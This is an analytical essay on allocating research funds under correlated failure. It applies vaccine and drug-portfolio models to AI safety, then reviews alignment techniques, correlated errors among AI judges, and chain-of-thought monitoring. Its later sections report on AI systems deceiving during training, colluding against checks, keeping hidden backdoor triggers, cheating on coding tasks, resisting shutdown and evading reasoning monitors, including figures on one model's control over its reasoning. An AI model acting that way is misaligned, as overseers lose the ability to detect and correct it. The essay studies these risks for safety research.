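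For the United States, the best portfolio contained 27 vaccine candidates and enough capacity to make 462 million courses a month. That capacity would cost about $55 billion, assuming a price of $10 for the capacity to make one course a year. The expected benefit was $923 per person, against a cost of $170. Only about a fifth of the capacity was expected to produce a successful vaccine.

The recommended portfolio changes with the assumptions:

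| Assumption changed (United States) | Candidates | Courses a month (millions) | Cost ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 462 | 55 |
| Vaccines arrive six months earlier, not three | 30 | 476 | 57 |
| Capacity costs $4 | 30 | 790 | 38 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | 187 | 90 |
| Candidates half as likely to fail at the last hurdle | 25 | 337 | 40 |
| RNA platform has a 0.8 chance, not 0.6 | 24 | 448 | 54 |
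| Higher correlation within sub-types | 30 | 407 | 49 |

A tenfold increase in price cuts the number of vaccine candidates from 30 to 12, but total spending more than doubles. When each candidate is more likely to succeed, the United States spends less because it needs fewer backups, while middle-income countries spend more because capacity that was too risky becomes worth buying.

The result for higher correlation doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because candidates also became more likely to succeed. Ahuja and colleagues doubled the chance of failure at the sub-type hurdle and halved it at the last one, intending to keep each candidate's overall chance of success constant. But for a candidate that hasn't reached human trials, the chance of clearing both hurdles rises from 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.11 to 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34. In phase 3 it rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The portfolio may include more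 candidates because early-stage vaccines became much more likely to succeed. That would also explain why the expected benefit rose to $984 per person, when higher correlation alone should have lowered it.

Halving the budget would have reduced the expected benefit worldwide only from $137 to $109 per person. Poor countries did best by backing only the candidates most likely to succeed, and low-income countries averaged slightly more than one candidate each.

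### What the United States bought

Governments spent less than the model recommended. One of the co-authors recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that they met "sticker shock" everywhere they went.

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, used a simpler rule. According to gutsandgrowth's blog post *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, the plan was eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms. The post quotes *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), in which the programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, and a colleague, Hepburn, described the strategy. Slaoui said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that the aim was to "hedge the risk of failure, the risks of delay, the risk of poor execution".

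The programme diversified only among candidates that met its criteria. According to its Senate testimony, *On Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), a candidate needed good early data, the ability to enter a large trial quickly, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. It also had to use one of the four platforms that the programme considered most likely to work.

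By March 2021, the portfolio consisted of six candidates on three platforms. Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) gives their status:

| Platform | Candidate | Preliminary effectiveness | US emergency authorisation by March 1, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | 95% | Yes |
| mRNA | Moderna | 94.5% | Yes |
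| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | 72% | Yes |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca/Oxford | 70% | No |
| Protein | Novavax | 95.6% | No |
| Protein | Sanofi/GSK | Still in phase 1/2 | No |

The contracts total about $18 billion, a third of the model's figure for capacity alone, even though they also paid for doses. Another federal agency had funded a seventh candidate, a viral-vector vaccine from Merck and IAVI, but it had already failed for lack of effectiveness.

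All six vaccines were eventually endorsed by the World Health Organization or approved by American, British or European regulators (Airfinity, 2024). But the model's definition of success included speed, and Sanofi's vaccine was much slower than Pfizer's.

We can use the model's probabilities to estimate how much spreading candidates over platforms helped. If all six candidates were in phase 3 and each platform's pair belonged to the same sub-type, the chance of at least one success would be 0.744. For six viral-vector candidates of a single sub-type, it would be only 0.567. A government that treated all candidates as independent would have calculated 0.842 for the mixed portfolio and 0.870 for the viral-vector one, and chosen the viral-vector one.

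Ahuja and colleagues say diversification turned out not to be critical because so many vaccines worked. They suggest that they may have been lucky, or may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates. One pandemic isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Many candidates would sometimes succeed together even if their outcomes were highly correlated, because they all benefit if a vaccine against the virus is possible.

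The mRNA vaccines are a better argument for the strategy. Their platform scored lower in the model than the older ones, yet they were the first to be authorised in the US and among the most effective. Spreading money over several platforms protects a funder against errors in its own probability estimates as well as against bad luck.

### What correlation does to a large portfolio

A larger portfolio doesn't necessarily protect against shared failure. In slides on drug finance, Lo (2021) gives 150 independent programmes, each with a 5% chance of success, an 87% chance of at least five successes. Suppose instead that all 150 depend on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, and that each has a 10% chance of success if it is. Each programme's overall chance of success is still 5%, but the chance of at least five successes falls to about 50%. Adding another 150 programmes that depend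 on the same assumption would make almost no difference.

*Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, by Lo and Siah, presents a more detailed model. It simulates a fund that raises $300 million from bonds and $275 million from shareholders, and buys 23 early-stage drugs for rare diseases. Each drug then passes or fails a series of trial phases.

To correlate the results, they used a single-factor Gaussian copula. In this model, each drug has a hidden score, partly its own and partly shared by all the drugs, and passes a phase if the score is high enough. The threshold is set to match the drug's own chance of passing, so raising the correlation leaves that chance unchanged. This isolates the effect of correlation better than the test in the vaccine paper does.

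| Outcome for the fund | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders lose money | 10.9% | 19.3% | 24.4% |
| Shareholders earn over 25% a year | 6.7% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| The riskier bonds default | 0.20% | 0.54% | 0.87% |
| Expected annual return to shareholders | 11.9% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

Correlation makes both very bad and very good results more likely but has only a small effect on the expected annual return. The average total return over the fund's life rises, which Lo and Siah attribute to rare simulations in which many drugs reach phase 3 together. Correlation only harms bondholders, because they are exposed to the bad results and gain nothing from the very good ones.

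The fund's results are as sensitive to the drugs' success rates as they are to correlation. If every drug is a tenth less likely to pass each phase, shareholders have a 20.9% chance of losing money with no correlation, slightly higher than with the original rates and a correlation of 0.2. A funder that models correlation carefully could still be badly wrong if its estimated success rates are a little too high.

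Lo and Siah found no historical estimates of the correlation between drug projects. They assumed 0.2 as their main case, reasoning that many rare diseases have unrelated genetic causes. They also suggested limiting how many projects a fund buys for any one group of diseases or family of biological targets. Conter and Ion (2025) report in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* that approval outcomes are becoming more correlated because drug programmes increasingly pursue the same biological targets.

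### Does the model transfer to AI safety?

The vaccine model's layers of shared failure also apply to AI safety research. A monitor for written reasoning works only if future systems belong to the current paradigm, if monitoring their reasoning is a workable technique, and if this particular monitor is good enough. A rival monitor shares the first two conditions, while a tool that reads internal activations shares only the first. A funder could list the conditions behind each of its proposals without much mathematics.

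However, the top layer is different for AI safety. Several vaccine platforms could work at once, and several did, but the first very advanced AI system can't both belong to the current paradigm and have an entirely new architecture, so projects built for those two cases can't both help with that system. Safety projects also don't fit neatly into a tree. For example, two techniques may both need readable text, while one of them also needs human judges who can follow it. The table of worlds in the worked example handles such overlaps more easily.

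In the vaccine model, government money buys factories but doesn't change a vaccine candidate's chance of success. A research grant is supposed to raise a project's chance of success, so a safety funder needs to know how much its money would raise that chance, which the vaccine model can't estimate.

The hardest input to replace is the base rate of success. The economists could look at how often earlier vaccines had moved from one trial phase to the next, but there is no such record for safety methods on systems that don't exist yet. Given how sensitive the drug fund was to a 10% error, I would not trust any precise total from a safety version of the model.

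Safety research also lacks an endpoint like a phase 3 result. The American vaccine trials used common endpoints, and a candidate's estimated chance of clearing the model's last hurdle rose from 0.14 to as much as 0.50 as it advanced. A good result for a safety method on today's AI models justifies a much smaller increase. Some of the shared layers, such as whether new AI models still write readable reasoning, are easier to observe.

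AI safety also has no agreed value for success. The $55 billion recommendation for vaccines depended on putting a price on each month of the pandemic. Without an equivalent figure, a safety funder can't use the vaccine model to set a total budget or decide how much a second working method would be worth.

Comparisons between projects are more robust. Suppose a funder gives a probability of 0.60 to a world where one family of methods is usable, and 0.15 to a separate world that needs another family. It wants at least one success, and every project has the same chance of succeeding in its own world. The value of success and the next project's chance of success then cancel out of the comparison. The funder should keep backing the first family until the chance that all its projects fail in the world where it is usable drops below 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The next grant should then go to the second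 family.

How soon the funder should switch from the first family still depends on the missing base rate. The funder should switch after four projects if each has a 30% chance of success in its own world, and after 28 if each has a 5% chance. Whatever the base rate, spending on the first family alone can't raise the overall chance of success above 60%.

It made sense for a poor country with money for only one vaccine to choose the candidate most likely to work, because it was buying doses for its own people. That advice doesn't apply to small funders of AI safety research, because a working safety method could help everyone, whoever paid for it. If others are already backing the methods most likely to work, a small funder may do the most good with an unusual project that would be a poor choice if it were the only one funded.

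Operation Warp Speed's rule of two candidates per platform is the easiest part of its model to copy, because it requires only a rough sense of which approaches are plausible. But it treats all approaches that pass the initial screening alike, even if some are more likely to succeed. A safety funder could reserve more grants for the more promising approaches, and should be willing to leave a grant unawarded if no good proposal comes in.

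## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques, which are ways of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. They asked under which conditions each technique would fail and how many of those conditions the techniques share.

### Defence in depth

Dung and Mai start from *defence in depth*, the practice of using several protections so that a system stays safe when some fail. Nuclear power plants, for example, have surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. The idea is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it when describing their safety work.

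Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as with only one technique.

A small amount of correlation can remove most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, and they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than in the independent case. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing would be just as reliable.

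### The techniques and the conditions

Three of the techniques adjust a model using judgements of what good output looks like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on human raters. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements the raters with an AI model that applies written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model on imperfect labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the more capable model will outperform its supervisor.

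The other four techniques differ more from one another. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner, on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a human splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them. Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world.

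A *failure mode* is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Dung and Mai consider seven:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's *safety tax*, meaning its cost, often in performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or their capabilities jump suddenly.
- Deception: models develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned early in their training.
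- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate to defeat the check.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table below, "fails" means Dung and Mai count the condition as a failure mode of the technique, and "holds" means they don't.

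| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
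| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Each cell is based on a short argument. Human feedback fails at very high capability because people can't tell whether an answer far beyond their own skills is correct. Debate fails there too, because people could no more judge a debate between such systems than gorillas could judge one between humans, whatever the format. Collusion doesn't make human feedback fail, because no AI system takes part in the judging. Deception doesn't make Scientist AI fail, because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone.

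### Turning the table into a ranking

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all fail in the same five conditions: capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation and generalisation. The latter two also fail when systems collude, so by this table they add nothing to human feedback. All three are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, so a funder can reasonably expect laboratories to use them anyway. The next grant should then go to a technique that still works when those three have failed. A simple measure of this is how many of the five shared conditions the technique closes, meaning that it holds in them:

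| Technique | Shared conditions closed (of 5) | Own failure modes (of 7) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Representation engineering | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Debate | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Human feedback | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A standalone ranking of techniques by their number of failure modes gives almost the same order, partly because five of the seven columns are shared conditions. A technique that closes many of those conditions can't have many failure modes.

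The two rankings differ lower down. Human feedback and debate have five failure modes each, but debate also has an unclear cell, so a standalone ranking puts human feedback slightly ahead. However, debate closes one of the five shared conditions, while human feedback closes none. If unclear cells count as failures, Scientist AI has three failure modes and drops behind iterated amplification and representation engineering in the standalone ranking, but it still closes four shared conditions.

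A funder with money for two techniques has to recount the open conditions after choosing the first. If it starts with Scientist AI, only the capability condition remains open. Either representation engineering or iterated amplification would close it, but debate would not. If it starts with representation engineering, the deception and generalisation conditions remain open, and debate would close one of them. Debate is therefore worth funding only if the funder has ruled out Scientist AI and iterated amplification.

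### How easily the order changes

How iterated amplification ranks depends on which part of the paper one follows. In the table it survives deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only two techniques that early deception may not defeat. If that is right, iterated amplification closes three shared conditions instead of four, the same number as representation engineering. It also has four failure modes of its own, which is clearly worse than representation engineering.

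Dung and Mai's treatment of representation engineering has a smaller inconsistency. When they compare it with debate, they write as if it were immune to dangerous generalisation, which would raise the number of failure modes it avoids to four. But in their detailed analysis, they call dangerous generalisation a key failure mode, because training a model on its internal representations might teach it to deceive more effectively. The table matches the detailed analysis, so three is probably the right number.

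The safety tax has the largest effect. Scientist AI and iterated amplification both fail in that column, since systems built with them would probably be less capable or much more expensive than ordinary ones. A technique that nobody adopts closes no conditions, so if developers won't accept the tax, representation engineering comes first with three closed, followed by debate with one. A funder who is unsure whether they will can weight the counts by the chance of adoption. Scientist AI then beats representation engineering only if it is more than three quarters as likely to be adopted.

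The counts also weight every condition equally. If at most one condition will arise, a funder who thinks early deception is more likely than capability, emergent misalignment and evaluation problems combined should prefer debate to representation engineering.

### What Dung and Mai recommend

Dung and Mai advise researchers to often prefer a technique whose failure modes differ from those of the others, even if it is somewhat more likely to fail. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising in theory because they have the fewest failure modes, though representation engineering ties with iterated amplification in their table. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on human annotations and has no obvious performance ceiling. They doubt that private laboratories would pay the safety tax, so they suggest publicly financed projects, and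 they also want political action to make developers more willing to pay such taxes. The UK's Alignment Project has since made a grant for LawZero's work on Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai's second recommendation is to combine debate with representation engineering. If debate turns out to be affordable, the two techniques between them cover every condition except dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on fitting debate into the usual training process, which they think the laboratories are well placed to do. They also call generalisation a pressing research area, because it threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

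Debate and representation engineering can fail together, which weakens the case for combining them. Representation engineering fails if models deceive early, and debate fails if models collude. If only one of these happens, the other technique still works, but if both happen, both techniques fail.

An invented example shows how much this matters. It leaves out the safety tax and assumes that each of the other six conditions has an independent 20% chance of arising and always defeats the techniques that fail in it. Human feedback then fails with probability 0.67. Adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation leaves this at 0.67. Adding representation engineering reduces it to 0.36, and adding debate reduces it only to 0.29. Debate prevents failure only when early deception is the sole condition to arise, which has a probability of about 0.07. Debate could still be worth funding if it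 is cheap, but it doesn't cover deception in the way the table suggests.

### How much weight the table can bear

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. The cells in their table are two people's judgements, some based on thin evidence. For example, the best-known experiments on emergent misalignment used OpenAI models, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trains those models on AI feedback. Dung and Mai infer that AI feedback offers no protection because it works much like human feedback. Their inference is plausible. Still, a funder could cheaply ask several other researchers to fill in the table independently and see where they disagree.

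A yes-or-no cell also doesn't show how likely a failure is. The definition requires only a non-negligible chance, so a technique that fails 5% of the time in some condition gets the same mark as one that always fails. The table doesn't give probabilities for the conditions either. Both omissions make it much less informative than the earlier worked example, which gave each project's chance of success in each world. Two techniques that each have a 5% chance of failing in the same condition could still back each other up well there, if whatever makes one fail doesn't affect the other.

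Some of the techniques may not work together, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all apply to a model that has already learned most of its abilities in pretraining. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods. If two techniques can't be used on the same system, funding both gives developers a choice between them, which is a useful hedge but doesn't provide two layers of protection. Dung and Mai also see value in keeping a technique in reserve, such as a training method to switch to if models start resisting shutdown.

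The paper covers only techniques that shape a system through training or design. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. A funder that used the five-condition count to allocate its whole budget would therefore miss some of the best candidates for independent layers.

A commenter on press coverage of the paper made the more basic objection that correlation between accidental failures is the wrong thing to study, because an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures coincide. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post that had made the same multiplication argument for using many techniques, raised the same worry and answered that a misaligned AI would not know exactly which defences its developers had in place. That answer is weaker for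 published techniques, which a model may have learned about in training. The objection is strong against precise figures such as one in ten billion, but weaker against the table, which already has columns for deception and collusion. It also gives funders another reason to avoid techniques that a single strategy could defeat.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

No comparable measurements exist for the techniques in the table, but researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter for every technique that uses one model to judge or teach another.

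*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

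Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, which they grouped by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers, similarity rose with capability.

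Two of the techniques' main ingredients, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, may work less well when the models involved are similar. Nine AI judges marked other models' answers and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family 67%. In tests of weak-to-strong generalisation with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student improved more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. Both ingredients may therefore get worse if models continue to become more alike. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that similarity is the cause, and it comes from multiple-choice questions.

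More recent studies express the loss as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges the panel has, this can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member, when independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicts less than one.

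Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses, and these are the results for 400 such pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
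| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, so using models from several companies gave little protection. Adding the five much weaker models to the six strong ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to and slightly raised its accuracy, but the three best models alone were more accurate still. These differences in accuracy are only six or seven pairs out of 400, so they may be due to chance.

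An average correlation can also mislead. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. This is a point in favour of Dung and Mai's approach, because a table of conditions, unlike an average, shows which techniques fail together.

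Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately and their versions failed together more often than independence would predict. In the repeat, AI coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 versions passed an initial test. Across a million test inputs, at least two versions failed on 429, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

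Even so, taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average for a trio would have been about 0.3. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, covering 224 problems and twelve models, in which a vote among five versions achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given.

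These results suggest that Dung and Mai's table is missing a condition, in which a judge has the same blind spot as the model it is judging. This differs from collusion, where AI systems cooperate against their overseers, because the judge will miss the same errors without any cooperation. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation would probably fail in this condition too, and so might debate if developers replaced the human judge with an AI model to save money. Human feedback would be less exposed, so the three established techniques may be a little less alike than they appear in the table.

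A funder can't tell from these measurements how often two safety techniques fail together, since both can fail on the same model for reasons unrelated to multiple-choice answers. There is some direct evidence that safety techniques fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model. Goel and colleagues mention that researchers proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects. Goel and colleagues suggest that grant-makers could check whether their research bets really differ by measuring how similar models become after different safety techniques. For techniques that already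 run on today's models, a funder could do this fairly cheaply before paying for a second technique.

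## Research that assumes today's paradigm continues

Dung and Mai, as outsiders, had to infer what each technique depends on. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind states the assumptions behind its own safety research and explains why it expects them to hold.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

| Assumption | Main argument for it | Research that relies on it |
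|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | It has a strong record, and no rival comes close | Oversight, training and monitoring methods for today's kind of model |
| AI won't stop at human ability | AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the outputs of other AI systems |
| Timelines are uncertain and may be short | Forecasts vary widely, and forecasters have a poor record | "Anytime" methods that a developer could put in place at short notice |
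| AI may speed up its own development | Some growth models allow it | Using AI to do safety research |
| Progress is roughly continuous | Large jumps are rare in heavily researched technologies | Testing methods on each generation of models before the next arrives |

The first assumption matters most for a funder, though the paper's extended abstract lists only the other four. Google DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly, as developers scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and looking for algorithms that use them more efficiently.

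One reason to expect today's paradigm to last is that its inputs can keep growing. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, and the paper cites an estimate that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. Also, a rival approach would start far behind, because companies have already spent their money on hardware and staff for the present one. As long as the present approach keeps producing results, they have little reason to pay for another.

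Google DeepMind makes a weaker claim about the fourth assumption. Whether automated research would lead to runaway growth depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in software makes the next one come sooner. The best data are for computer chess, where *r* is estimated at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Google DeepMind concludes only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

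### What follows if an assumption fails

Google DeepMind considers two ways the current paradigm could end. Progress could nearly stop before AI becomes capable of severe harm, which would make the research less relevant but also reduce the danger. Or a new paradigm could replace the current one, in which case many of Google DeepMind's plans would no longer be appropriate and it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

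These two failures affect a ranking differently. Suppose we add a fourth world to the four-project example, with a 20% chance that progress stalls. If no project has a payoff there, every project and every pair loses a fifth of its value and the ranking stays the same. A funder can therefore ignore the chance of a stall when choosing between projects, although it matters for how much to spend on AI safety in total. A replacement can change the ranking, because some projects would still have a payoff and others wouldn't.

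The second, third and fourth assumptions are mostly precautions. If AI takes until 2060 or never passes human ability, Google DeepMind will have prepared for a harder problem than the one it faces. Being wrong about continuity is more dangerous, because a sudden large jump could produce a system on which nobody had tested the methods. The paper accepts that a new paradigm could bring such a jump, so the first and last assumptions may well fail together.

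The paradigm could also continue while a narrower assumption fails. The most important example is the assumption that people can read a system's reasoning. Google DeepMind doesn't include this among its five assumptions, and treats readable reasoning as a design choice that makes systems easier to oversee but may reduce performance. A system trained on vast amounts of data would still fit Google DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm even if nobody could read its reasoning, as in world B of the four-project example.

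### Why people can read a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, gives the standard account. In a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all leading models, information moves upwards through a fixed number of layers and comes out as a piece of text. An intermediate result can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it in again. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's memory.

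That doesn't explain why people can understand what a model writes. A model could in principle use words to mean something quite different from what they mean to us. Korbak and colleagues think models mostly don't, because they learned from huge amounts of human writing before any training in reasoning.

Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This gives a monitor more reasoning to check, but it is a weaker basis for safety than a need to write the reasoning out, because a model could lose the habit without losing any ability. Even when a task does require written reasoning, the text may contain only the harmless part of it.

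Models' written reasoning could stop being readable in several ways. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so it has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. If they start rewarding reasoning that is short or sounds safe, the text may stop reflecting what drives the answer. Training the answers to look good can have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning. Even without these pressures, much more reinforcement learning could cause the reasoning to drift away from ordinary English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand it.

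A second threat is that models get better at reasoning internally, so that fewer tasks require any text. A third is a change of architecture, which has already begun. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that part of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, uses a method called recurrent depth. A block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before any text comes out, so the model can take more steps without writing them down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI had limited its use of this method to keep the reasoning legible.

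Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts off work on goal drift, where a model's goals shift as it forms new concepts while running. One reason it gives is that current architectures can do only limited step-by-step reasoning, so the problem may not arise without a significant architectural innovation. Research on goal drift would become more urgent under the same conditions that made monitoring written reasoning less useful.

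### What the measurements show

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade other models' reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. These early results were encouraging, with several leading models receiving high grades on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how models reason by default, so it can't show how they would behave if they were trying to avoid detection.

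OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) went further, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor predicts things of interest about a model's behaviour. Some evaluations change something in the model's surroundings and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

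Most leading models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading a model's reasoning worked much better than looking only at its actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially affect monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined.

Model size was more of a concern. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute and slightly lower ability that come with using the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. This is a special case of the safety tax in Dung and Mai's table, and developers may likewise be unwilling to adopt a method that requires it.

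In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models also had little control over their own reasoning. It gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Can't Hide Their Thinking*). The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide something from a monitor.

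Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post that quotes the model's system card at length, gives figures for how often models followed instructions about how to reason when their reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

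Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, before Astra fails half the time without written reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Progress would then have accelerated markedly since *Think Fast* (2026), which made such estimates for earlier models. The estimate is rough because the existing tests are too easy for Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase on mathematical problems, but warned that Astra might have seen some of them in training.

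OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules overall. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so if a harmful task needs long reasoning, that reasoning should still be visible.

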